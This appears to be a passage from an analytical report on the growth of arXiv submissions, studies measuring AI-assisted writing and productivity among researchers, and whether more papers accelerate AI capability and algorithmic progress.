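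The forecast covers only these three fields. "AI-engaged" seems to mean that AI is part of the research itself. A physicist who trains a neural network to sort particle collisions would count, and one who asks a chatbot to polish an abstract presumably would not. The forecast therefore predicts how far AI will spread as a scientific tool, not how many papers AI tools will help write or how fast AI research will grow.

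A tenfold rise in eight years is growth of 33% a year, similar to recent growth in AI papers. Unlike a count of papers, which has no fixed limit, a share cannot exceed 100%. At the same rate, the share would reach that limit around 2034, so its growth must eventually slow.

### Extending the trend to 2030

The simplest way to forecast a count is to assume that its latest growth rate will continue. Submissions to arXiv rose 29.5% between September 2024 and September 2025, and the same rise over the next year would have given about 34,500 in September 2026. arXiv received 40,363, which was 17% more than this forecast.

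A forecaster who used more recent data and applied the 27% growth of the first eight months of 2026 would have predicted about 33,800 and missed by slightly more.

Small differences in the assumed rate matter more as the forecast gets longer. Starting from September 2026, with 1,345 submissions a day across all subjects, three rates give very different results for September 2030:

| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Growth over four years | Submissions a day, September 2030 |
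|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Machine learning papers, 2022–2026 | 1.9 times | 2,600 |
| 30% | All of arXiv, September 2024 to September 2025 | 2.9 times | 3,800 |
| 51.5% | All of arXiv, September 2025 to September 2026 | 5.3 times | 7,100 |

The highest forecast is 2.7 times the lowest, even though every growth rate comes from arXiv's recent history. Using the average growth rate from 2016 to 2024, 9.6%, would give about 1,900 submissions a day. The forecasts also depend on the starting point. If September 2026 was a temporary peak and the underlying level was closer to 33,800 submissions, the 30% forecast falls from 3,800 a day to 3,200.

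Of the three, 30% seems the most reasonable central assumption, since it is near growth in both the year to September 2025 and the first eight months of 2026. The range around it should be wide, because a forecast with a fixed rate misses changes in growth. The crowds of early 2021 expected too many papers because growth was slowing, while the extrapolation to September 2026 was too low because growth was speeding up.

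### What could break the trend

Growth rates are fairly stable when a count depends on things that change slowly, such as the number of trained researchers and the months of work in each paper. AI tools can make the count depend less on these. If a paper takes eight months, two of them spent writing, a tool that eliminated the writing time would give a one-time increase in output of a third. If AI tools can also run the experiments or, worse, invent plausible ones, the researcher's time hardly limits the number of manuscripts. The count then depends mostly on how many papers people want to post and how many arXiv will accept, and past growth is a poor guide to either.

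The shortage of people to check papers pushes the other way. Conferences draw many of their reviewers from their authors, so the supply of reviewers grows when more people enter the field, but not when each author writes more papers. If every author submits three papers instead of one and reviews no more than before, each paper can receive only a third as much attention. Organisers then have to reject more papers without review, accept weaker reviews or limit submissions. arXiv's moderators face the same problem. These pressures can build up for years with little effect on the number of papers until a new rule changes it suddenly.

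Relabelling papers can make a forecast for a single category such as cs.AI inaccurate. It was unlikely to affect the RAND questions much, because a paper with any of the five labels counted. New rules, such as the one on computer science surveys, can also disrupt counts that cover several categories.

arXiv's limit of two papers a month per submitter changes what a forecaster has to predict. At 7,100 submissions a day, arXiv would receive about 213,000 in September 2030, which would require at least 106,000 different submitters that month. The 40,363 submissions of September 2026 would have needed only about 20,000. Under the cap, AI tools can raise the total only until everyone who submits has reached two papers a month, and further growth has to come from more people submitting. Because arXiv describes the limit as a stopgap, a forecast for 2030 also has to guess whether it will still be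 in force.

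## What AI assistance has done to researchers' output: studies of published papers

A field's paper count can rise because more people write papers, because each person writes more, or because researchers divide the same work into smaller pieces. Simple arithmetic links the number of people to the number of papers:

papers = authors × papers per author ÷ authors per paper.

"Papers per author" counts a joint paper once for every name on it. If 1,000 authors each appear on three papers a year, and the average paper has three authors, the field produces 1,000 papers. If teams then grow so that each paper has four authors and each author appears on four papers, the field still produces 1,000 papers, but each researcher's yearly count rises by a third. If a group instead splits one experiment into two papers, the field's total and each member's count both rise by one extra paper, although the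 group has done no more research.

There is little data on AI researchers themselves. More work per person and more newcomers probably both contribute to the growth in AI research output, but the largest studies that follow individual authors leave AI out. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) excluded the core AI subfields so that the boom in AI research would not distort its estimates. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025) studied the social sciences. How well these findings apply to AI researchers depends on how similar the fields are.

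### How researchers detect machine-written text

Few authors say which of their papers a chatbot helped to write, so researchers have to infer it from the text. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use some words far more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1% of abstracts written by people and 11% of those written by a model. If 80% of this year's abstracts were written by people and 20% by a model, the word would appear in 3% of them. Researchers can therefore work backwards from the 3% to the 20%. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) did this for many words at once in peer reviews at AI conferences, choosing the machine-written share that made the observed word frequencies most likely. They estimated that LLMs had produced or substantially altered up to 17% of the text. The method estimates the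 share for a whole collection but cannot identify which papers a model helped to write.

The result depends on which model and instructions the researchers use to produce their sample of machine writing. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) did not need such a sample. According to a Russian news report, *9 из 10 научных биомедицинских статей к концу 2025 года* (2026), the study tracked 379 words in about 1.2 million biomedical papers. It fitted a straight line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022, extended the line to 2025, and treated any excess above it as a sign of LLM use. An estimated 89% of papers showed this sign by the end of 2025.

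Earlier estimates for 2024 were only 12–16%, partly because they were lower bounds. If the share of texts containing a word rises by ten percentage points, LLMs must have been used on at least 10% of the texts, but they may have been used on many more without adding that word. In simulations, the new method's error stayed within two percentage points, but real vocabulary may not follow a straight line. The estimate would also be too high if people who read a lot of machine-written prose pick up its vocabulary, and too low if authors avoid the telltale words.

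Estimates of LLM use also depend on how much text is checked as one unit. Kobak found signs of LLM use in 32% of paragraphs in methods sections, but in over half of whole methods sections. A paper counts as LLM-assisted if even one passage was altered, so the share of text altered could be lower than the 89% reported for papers.

The other approach is to train a classifier, a program that learns to tell human from machine writing from labelled examples of both. It gives each text a score, and researchers choose a threshold above which they flag it. Some human texts will also exceed the threshold. If *s* is the true share of machine-written texts, *d* the proportion of them that the classifier catches, and *f* the proportion of human texts it flags by mistake, then

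flagged share = *s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*,

which rearranges to

*s* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Researchers can estimate *f* from papers that predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since almost none of them can contain LLM text. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) ran two detectors on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. Liang's word-frequency method wrongly attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to LLMs. Pangram, a commercial classifier, made no such errors in the sample. Without a correction, the word-frequency method would have shown a large gap in LLM use between reviews and other papers even before ChatGPT's release.

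False positives matter most when AI use is rare. *MELD* (2026), which ran a classifier on more than 1.3 million arXiv papers, flagged 4.1% of the text in 2023 and 25.4% in January–July 2026. It also flagged about 1% of text from before ChatGPT, so roughly a quarter of the text flagged in 2023 may have been written by humans, compared with about 4% in 2026. This is a problem for studies that date an author's adoption of AI from their first flagged paper, because the earliest flags are the most likely to be wrong.

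### How much of arXiv shows signs of AI writing

arXiv's rule against unreviewed surveys and position papers prompted Elazar and Antoniak to compare how common AI writing is in these papers and in the rest of computer science. Both detectors, run on titles and abstracts, showed steep growth. With the word-frequency method, after correction, the LLM share rose from 12.9% in 2023 to 28.2% in 2025 for reviews, and from 6.2% to 18.9% for other papers. Pangram's figures rose from 7.4% to 43.3% and from 2.7% to 23.3%. Reviews were more likely to contain LLM writing but were so much rarer that other papers accounted for nearly six times as many of the flagged papers in 2025.

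cs.AI, the fastest-growing of the main AI categories, also had the highest share flagged for signs of AI writing, at 13.0% over the period studied. Machine learning followed at 9.9%, language at 8.8%, computer vision at 7.0% and robotics at 6.7%. This fits the idea that AI tools contributed to cs.AI's growth, though newcomers who write about chatbots may also be the people most inclined to use them.

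An abstract is only a rough guide to whether the full paper is AI-written. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, and it flagged only 57.9% of them. Some authors apparently use a chatbot for the abstract and little else. The test left out papers with a human-written abstract and a machine-written body, but these also exist. The maker of another detector, unslop (2026), reports papers that scored under 20% on the abstract and over 70% on the body.

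For its own study, unslop scored the full text of 12,750 arXiv papers. It sampled about 25 papers a month in each of ten fields from January 2023 to July 2026, plus eight months in 2021 and 2022. It used each paper's first version so that text added in later revisions would not be counted in an earlier month. The flagged share peaked near 39% in early 2026 and was about 32% in the latest full quarter. The 0.4% flagged from before ChatGPT is not a finding, because unslop set its threshold to flag exactly that share of the older papers. Those papers do show that the rise is not just a constant error in the detector.

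If the detector catches 85% of machine-written academic text, as its maker reports, correcting for the text it misses raises the share from 32% to about 37%. The share for arXiv as a whole is probably higher, because the study gives ten fields equal weight, but computer science supplied about 48% of arXiv's papers in September 2025 and had a flagged share of 65%. Computer science alone would contribute about 31 percentage points to arXiv's overall flagged share.

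At the other extreme, only 0.7% of mathematics papers exceeded the threshold. unslop warns that its detector may be poor at judging mathematical prose, and other evidence supports this. *SnapJudge* (2026) built a detector for text full of formulas and applied it to one random proof from each of a sample of papers in mathematics, computer science and other fields. It flagged 17.6% of proofs from August 2026 and 0.008% of those from before ChatGPT. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) counted authors' disclosures instead. The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Disclosures and detectors need not agree, because an author who used AI to find a proof may still have written every sentence.

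| Study | Text | Period | Share with signs of AI writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and Antoniak, word frequencies | Computer science abstracts, excluding reviews | 2025 | 18.9% |
| Elazar and Antoniak, Pangram | Computer science abstracts, excluding reviews | 2025 | 23.3% |
| Elazar and Antoniak, Pangram | Full texts, excluding reviews | 2025 | 16% |
| *SnapJudge* | Proofs in arXiv papers | August 2026 | 17.6% |
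| *MELD* | Sections of arXiv papers | January–July 2026 | 25.4% |
| unslop | Full arXiv texts, ten fields weighted equally | Latest full quarter to July 2026 | 32% |
| unslop | Full texts in computer science | Year to July 2026 | 65% |
| Kobak | Full biomedical texts | End of 2025 | 89% |

The estimates all show that AI writing has spread quickly, but they differ on how common it is. For computer science, they range from 16% to 65%, and their different dates can't fully explain the gap. The estimates depend heavily on how much a model must edit a text before the detector flags it. *MELD* classed most flagged text as polished or paraphrased, and less than 2% as generated from scratch. In some AI-related fields, its scores levelled off or fell in 2026, possibly because newer models write differently and are harder for it to detect.

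Both newcomers and experienced authors use the tools. Of 23,404 first authors who published both before 2023 and afterwards, 77% ranked higher on *MELD*'s scale of machine-like writing in the later period. About half would have ranked higher if the way people wrote had not changed.

These shares don't measure how many more papers researchers wrote because of AI. If every researcher used a chatbot only to polish finished papers, all new papers could show signs of AI while the total stayed the same. Measuring the effect on output requires following authors over time.

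### Authors before and after they adopt AI

Kusumegi and colleagues assembled 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, 676,000 from the social science server SSRN and 221,000 from the biology server bioRxiv. To identify LLM writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word patterns of the two versions. They counted an author as an "adopter" from the first manuscript whose abstract exceeded their threshold for LLM-like writing. They then compared the number of manuscripts adopters posted before and after that point with the number posted by similar authors who had not adopted.

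After researchers adopted AI, their output was 36.2% higher on arXiv, 52.9% higher on bioRxiv and 59.8% higher on SSRN than expected without it. The model compares each author with their own earlier record, so an author who was always prolific does not count as evidence for an AI effect. It uses non-adopters to account for other changes in output over the same months.

Filimonovic and colleagues studied peer-reviewed journal articles, so their data show whether the additional manuscripts get past reviewers. They started with 65 words that earlier studies had linked to LLMs, such as "delve" and "tapestry", and kept the twelve whose frequency at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. They classified an author as AI-assisted if those words made up a larger share of the author's titles and abstracts in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022. They then paired each of these 53,709 authors with one not classified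 as AI-assisted who had a similar publication history, career age, field and linguistic background.

They then estimated how the ratio between the two groups' output changed after 2022. For example, if the AI-assisted group went from 1.0 to 1.8 articles a year while the comparison group went from 1.0 to 1.2, the estimated gain would be 50%, because 1.8 is 50% more than 1.2. The actual estimates were 19% in 2023, 42% in 2024 and 72% in 2025. The average author in the sample published 0.64 articles in 2022, so a 72% gain is a little less than half an article a year.

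Larger teams explain only part of this. AI-assisted authors had 17% more distinct coauthors in 2025 than the comparison predicted, but they also published 36% more single-author articles. The main estimate of 72% controls for the number of coauthors, and without that control it is 79%.

### Why adopters may differ anyway

People who take up a new tool may be more ambitious, have just started a new job or have several projects nearly ready to submit. Matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe. Two economists may have identical records through 2022 even though one has just finished collecting data for five papers. If that economist then uses a chatbot to write them up, all five will appear in the comparison as an effect of the chatbot.

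These studies are also more likely to identify authors who write more papers as AI adopters, because each paper gives the detector another chance to find signs of AI use. Suppose AI has no effect on output and every abstract has a 30% chance of containing a marker word. An author with one article after 2022 has a 30% chance of using one, and an author with four has a 76% chance. If neither used such words before, Filimonovic and colleagues' method is far more likely to classify the more productive author as AI-assisted. The AI-assisted group would then appear to have increased its output even though AI had no effect.

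Matching on earlier publications cannot remove this bias, because it arises from papers published after 2022. The bias could also produce part of the upward trend. The marker words were much more common in 2025 than in 2023, so someone who published heavily in 2025 was more likely to end up in the AI-assisted group. Alternative specifications gave gains of 52–88% for 2025, but the alternative definitions of an adopter also rely on text from the papers being counted. Misclassification can also narrow the measured gap, because researchers who use AI only for coding leave no trace of it in their abstracts and may end up in the comparison group.

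Kusumegi and colleagues face a similar difficulty and say that their study does not identify a causal effect. They note that people choose whether to adopt LLMs, that the date of adoption may depend on productivity, and that the method cannot show which coauthor used the LLM. Experiments on narrower research tasks avoid these problems by assigning the tools at random. The publication studies make it likely that many adopters now produce more papers, but their percentages are better read as rough upper estimates of the tools' effect in those fields and years.

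Even taken at face value, a 36% gain is too small to explain arXiv's recent growth. If every author adopted AI and gained that much, the total would be 36% above its previous path. The September 2026 total was about 63% above where it would have been if it had kept growing after September 2024 at its average rate for the previous eight years. That month was unusually busy, but the gap suggests that newer tools have had a larger effect, that more people are submitting papers, or that the field was already growing faster for other reasons.

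### What happened to the quality of papers

Before LLMs, complex prose was weak evidence of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences get longer and words have more syllables. Among preprints with no sign of LLM use, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among LLM-assisted preprints, more complex writing was instead associated with a lower chance of publication.

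The researchers found the same reversal at ICLR 2024, an AI conference, using 28,000 reviews of its 7,243 submissions and taking reviewers' scores as the measure of quality. This is some of the best evidence on AI research itself, but it concerns how well polished prose predicts quality and does not show that using an LLM makes a paper worse. A plausible explanation is that weak papers once tended to read badly, and a chatbot can now make them read like strong ones.

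The journal Organization Science has unusually complete data because its records include the papers it rejected. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines all 6,957 first submissions to the journal from January 2021 to February 2026. The journal received 42% more submissions in the two years after ChatGPT had spread than in the preceding two years. The researchers scored each abstract with Pangram, an AI-text detector, and compared the editors' decisions on papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

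| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers that an AI detector scored above 30% made up a quarter of submissions but only 11% of the invitations to revise. Light AI use did not visibly hurt a paper's chances. Editors probably weren't penalising AI use itself, since they had no detector scores and the researchers think editors were unlikely to have recognised the writing as AI-generated.

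Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of the growth in submissions to AI more firmly than their figures justify. AI-assisted submissions rose while submissions with little or no AI writing fell, so some authors must have used AI for papers they would have submitted anyway. Counting every AI-assisted paper as additional therefore overstates AI's effect. The researchers also list shrinking backlogs and greater productivity among the other possible causes.

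They also compared papers with high and low AI scores by the same author. In that comparison, the link between AI use and editors' decisions was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that much of the difference in the table comes from which authors use AI heavily, rather than from how AI changes their papers. But few researchers submit repeatedly to one journal, so the comparison may have been too small to detect a real effect.

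Incentives seem to matter as well. Some business schools had shifted their publishing towards a list of prestigious journals after rankings of schools based on the list began in 2005. Gartenberg and colleagues paired 48 of these schools with 48 others that had similar earlier records. AI-assisted submissions rose more at the schools that had made this shift. When careers depend on the number of papers in certain journals, researchers will submit more if a tool reduces the work each submission takes.

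The study also reports a decline in writing quality, measured mainly with Flesch scores. Kusumegi and colleagues used the same scores to measure complexity, which they treated as a mild sign of merit in human writing. Both studies show that LLM-assisted prose is harder to read. At Organization Science, it also contained more jargon, though less passive voice and hedging.

AI-assisted work looks better in studies of published articles than in studies of submissions. In the social sciences, Filimonovic and colleagues found that the average prestige of the journals in which AI-assisted authors published rose by about 1%. In 2025 these authors had 81% more articles in the top 5% of journals than expected from the comparison, and 71% more elsewhere. Their average journal prestige would probably have fallen if they had merely been splitting studies into minor papers. But the data exclude papers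 that were rejected everywhere and the time reviewers spent rejecting them. Leading journals also publish a limited number of articles, so some of the additional AI-assisted articles there may have displaced work by people who did not use AI.

### More papers on fewer topics

A larger literature is less useful if the new papers address the same questions. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied the use of AI as a research method, such as a neural network that predicts protein structures. They examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025, and most of that period came before LLMs. They trained a language model to read titles and abstracts and identify papers that used AI this way. It found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

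Scientists who used AI methods published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. These ratios are far larger than the gains found in the studies of AI-assisted writing, but they mostly compare different people. A scientist with many papers has more chances to include AI in one of them, and AI projects tend to attract well-funded groups. The advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers, though they could still differ in other ways.

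To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew equal-sized batches of AI and non-AI papers and measured how much of the space each batch spanned. The AI batches covered 4.63% less, seemingly mainly because AI methods work best on problems that already have large datasets. The comparison does not show that science as a whole now covers fewer topics. That would happen only if AI papers replaced work elsewhere instead of adding to it.

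Writing assistants may broaden what researchers read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that LLM adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and cited work that was slightly newer and slightly less famous. They also compared arXiv readers who arrived through the search engine Bing, which added an AI chatbot in February 2023, with those who came through Google. After the change, Bing users opened books 26.3% more often. This does not contradict the narrowing of topics, because a researcher can draw on more varied sources and still work on the same popular problem as others.

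### Language barriers and backlogs of real work

The additional papers may be sound research that poor English or lack of time used to keep from being published. Most leading journals publish in English, and a chemist in Seoul can spend weeks on wording that would take a colleague in London days. A chatbot that saves this time makes it easier to publish experiments the chemist has already done. If so, paper counts before 2023 understated how much sound research was being done, and the new tools have partly closed that gap.

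The pattern of gains fits this explanation. On arXiv, Kusumegi and colleagues estimated an increase of 43.0% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. On bioRxiv, the gain for the Asian group was 89.3%. Names are a crude guide to native language, but Filimonovic and colleagues also found larger gains in countries whose languages are distant from English. According to the news report on Kobak's study, estimated LLM use in 2025 was 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere.

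The same pattern would appear if the additional papers were weak. When writing takes less effort, it becomes easier to publish both good results that would have gone unpublished and poor ones that were not worth writing up before. Both effects would be largest for people who found writing hardest. At Organization Science, teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries were about 32 percentage points more likely to have a paper rejected without review, and heavier AI use did not reduce that gap. This is evidence against the idea that language was the main obstacle for those papers. But the number of sound papers that would never have reached the journal without AI cannot be determined from its records, and the case for removing language barriers depends on those papers.

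The backlog explanation is easier to test, at least in principle. A rise that came from clearing backlogs would fade as researchers ran out of unfinished papers. It should also be larger for established researchers, who have had more time to accumulate unfinished work. Filimonovic and colleagues instead found larger gains among researchers in the first seven years of their careers, which suggests that backlogs are not the main explanation. The gains also kept growing through 2025, but journals can take years to publish a paper, so much of that output may still have been old work.

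## Whether more papers bring faster AI progress

Even if every additional paper reported sound research, AI would improve faster only if developers found the useful papers and applied them. The argument that they would depends on open publication. Once one group publishes a method, any other group can try it just by reading the paper and running a test. It can also combine the method with its own, skip experiments that others have already run, and correct mistakes in the paper. On this view, more papers give every group more to build on.

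### A chain of papers from 2017 to 2024

Research on how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text is a well-documented example. In June 2017, researchers at Google posted a paper on the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. It processes a passage's words in parallel, while the LSTM (long short-term memory) networks it replaced read them one at a time. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for Transformers, formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and computing power. They advised a developer with ten times the computing power to make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text.

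Several of the largest models of the next two years were trained on comparatively little text. Then, in March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their model Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, took about the same computing power to train, and performed better. Two papers explained the disagreement in June 2024. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) recount in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that Kaplan's group had used small models, left some parameters out of its count, and kept the warm-up phase of training at a fixed length.

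DeepMind could correct OpenAI's advice because OpenAI had published it, and outsiders could later explain the error because both companies had published their work. But the three steps took 31, 26 and 27 months. A five-month conference review would have added less than a fifth to each. Much of the time went into experiments, and Hoffmann's group alone trained more than 400 models. A larger field might have caught the error sooner, but only if one of its researchers had enough computing power to check.

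Citation data suggest that researchers notice new AI work quickly. Tang and colleagues found that AI preprints from 2014 to 2019 received their first citation after about 0.2 years, or ten weeks, five times faster than those from 2000 to 2007. Part of this speedup comes from the growth in papers, because when more appear each week, one of them is likely to cite any given preprint sooner. The data also end in early 2020, so the recorded wait for a 2019 preprint could not be much longer than a year. And a citation may only mean that someone listed the paper among related work.

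### Paper counts and the Capabilities Index

A more direct test is to compare the number of papers with the performance of AI systems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Single benchmarks are poor for this purpose because they become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

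score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, which in the original study were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that did.

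The fit determines only relative positions, because adding ten to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

| September | arXiv submissions that month, all subjects | Best index score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20,569 | 136.6 (o1-mini) |
| 2025 | 26,646 | 150.0 (GPT-5) |
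| 2026 | 40,363 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) |

The index has risen at a roughly steady rate while the number of papers doubled. Growth in submissions went from 30% in the first year to 51% in the second, while the index rose by 13 points and then 17. The second rise depends heavily on the release of GPT-6 Astra, because the best score at the start of September 2026 was still 162.5. Astra's score, taken from Epoch's September 2026 page on the model, is the one used here for 2026. The straight line that Epoch AI fitted to the record-setting models up to June 2026 rises 14 points a year, and Astra's score falls within the range it predicts for September. From GPT-5 to Astra, the index rose about 16 points a year.

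The index sped up once, but growth in papers doesn't seem to have been the reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, but Goldsmith-Pinkham found that machine learning papers grew 18% a year both before and after 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the acceleration in three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. In those fields, a computer can check answers, and developers can use the results to train models. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

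These comparisons are suggestive, but they cannot show whether papers cause progress. Ho and colleagues found that the index tracks the logarithm of the time a skilled person needs for the longest tasks a model can usually complete, so a steady rise on the index can correspond to exponential growth in task length. On their original scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times as long each year. Whether AI progress looks steady or explosive, and how closely it resembles the growth in papers, depends on which measure is plotted.

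It may also be too early to see an effect. Most of the surge in papers came in 2026, and a technique published that summer could hardly have reached a model released in early September. If papers take a year or two to affect products, any acceleration would appear in 2027 or later. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their method would detect a doubling in the pace of progress. It usually took two or three months, but the method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

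The arXiv total also includes papers that weren't written to improve AI in general, such as those in physics and mathematics and many AI papers that apply existing models to a new problem. Developers' growing spending on chips raised the index as well. If improvements are getting harder to find, more papers may be needed just to keep progress steady, and the index might have slowed without them.

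### How fast methods improve

Studies of algorithmic progress remove one of these complications by separating the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. Ho and colleagues express a model's capability as *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is the computing power used to train it. Models in one family share the same methods, so comparing them shows how much additional computing power helps, which is *k*. A rise in *b* reflects better methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers can reach the same capability with exp(Δ*b*/*k*) times less computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated Δ*b* at 0.297 and *k* at 0.168, so the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 6 a year.

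That figure is very uncertain. The value of *k* is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), estimated that training efficiency doubled every eight months, or grew by a factor of 2.8 a year. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on one broad benchmark. They estimated that methods shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient between a period centred on spring 2023 and one centred on late 2024, or about 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates ranging from 1.1 to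 300 times a year. Its author guesses 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

All of these estimates rely on records of existing models, and outsiders often have to guess how much computing power those models used. Experiments avoid that problem, but so far they have used only very small models. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues instead removed individual methods from a small Transformer and retrained it, then extrapolated the results to the computing power of large models.

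| Study | Evidence | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Records of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | One benchmark, 2022–2025, shared methods only | about 3.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Many benchmarks | 6 times |
| Epoch AI | Its author's guess, all training | 10 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1 times |
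| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small experiments, public methods and text | 1.6 times |

### A few innovations account for most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the methods they removed had saved less than half of the computing power, and many less than a third. The savings also overlapped, so a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at small scale, not the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the individual gains.

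However, the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. It needed 7.9 times less computing power than an LSTM to reach a fairly easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If this trend held up to the scale of 2023 training runs, moving from LSTMs to Transformers would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 352. Switching from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's, which also helps more at larger scales, contributes another factor of 3.7, and all other improvements contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360 times. The first two factors account for 88% of that gain, measured in doublings.

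A measured rate of algorithmic progress can therefore depend on the baseline and on how fast computing power grows. Suppose nobody had discovered anything after the Transformer, but developers had kept increasing their computing power. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would still have grown every year, and a study that used the LSTM as its baseline would have recorded rapid algorithmic progress. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of one newer type of Transformer appears to grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs as computing budgets grow. But the newer type is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every size, so its yearly growth against that baseline is zero.

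The 88% depends on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 arithmetic operations, and the 2023 budgets were more than 100,000 times as large. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that the study does not test the effect of better data. The earlier *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for methods whose benefit grows with scale and judged their contribution negligible. But the two innovations in Gundlach and colleagues' study still account for most of the gain if the difference in scaling between the two designs is 25% larger or smaller than measured. It seems fairly secure that a few changes matter far more than the rest, though their exact share seems less certain.

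*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that cause and effect may partly run the other way. Developers may have ended up with methods suited to large budgets because their budgets were growing. If computing power had stayed fixed, researchers might have looked for and found methods that work well at small scale.

### What one more paper adds

If a few innovations account for most of the gain, the value of the average paper is a poor guide to the value of one more. At the growth rate in MoClaw's data, the four main AI categories on arXiv received about 400,000 papers from 2019 to 2025. Over those years, public training recipes changed in about eight ways, such as better optimisers and ways of encoding word order, which together made training 3.7 times as efficient. Most of the papers were about other things, so this comparison doesn't measure their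 worth, but it does show how large a literature can grow around a small number of methods that developers adopt.

One argument for publishing more papers is that nobody knows in advance which one will contain a breakthrough like the Transformer. If every paper had the same small chance, doubling the number of papers would double the expected number of breakthroughs. The gain would be smaller if many of the additional papers reported only minor variations on existing work. The period studied had only two major innovations, too few to show whether breakthroughs become more frequent as more papers are published.

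Computing power also limits the value of more papers. A method whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that it could even do worse than the old method. A university group can propose such a method but may lack the computing power to show that it works. More proposals of this kind would mostly add to developers' backlog of ideas to test.

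Much of the gain may also come from work that papers describe poorly. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge attributes most of it to better training data, although he sees signs that new methods have begun to contribute more. Patel and Han's small-scale experiments support his claim about data, but they caution that larger models may benefit less from carefully selected text, and that many new methods were mainly useful for keeping very large training runs from breaking down. A count of arXiv papers would initially have missed Muon, an optimiser that Millidge cites as a recent advance, because its inventor, Keller Jordan, first described it in a blog post.

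### Crowded fields

Researchers also have to find the useful papers. At 650 AI papers a day, a researcher who spent two minutes on each abstract would need nearly 22 hours a day. People therefore rely on shortcuts, such as following well-known groups and reading papers that others already cite.

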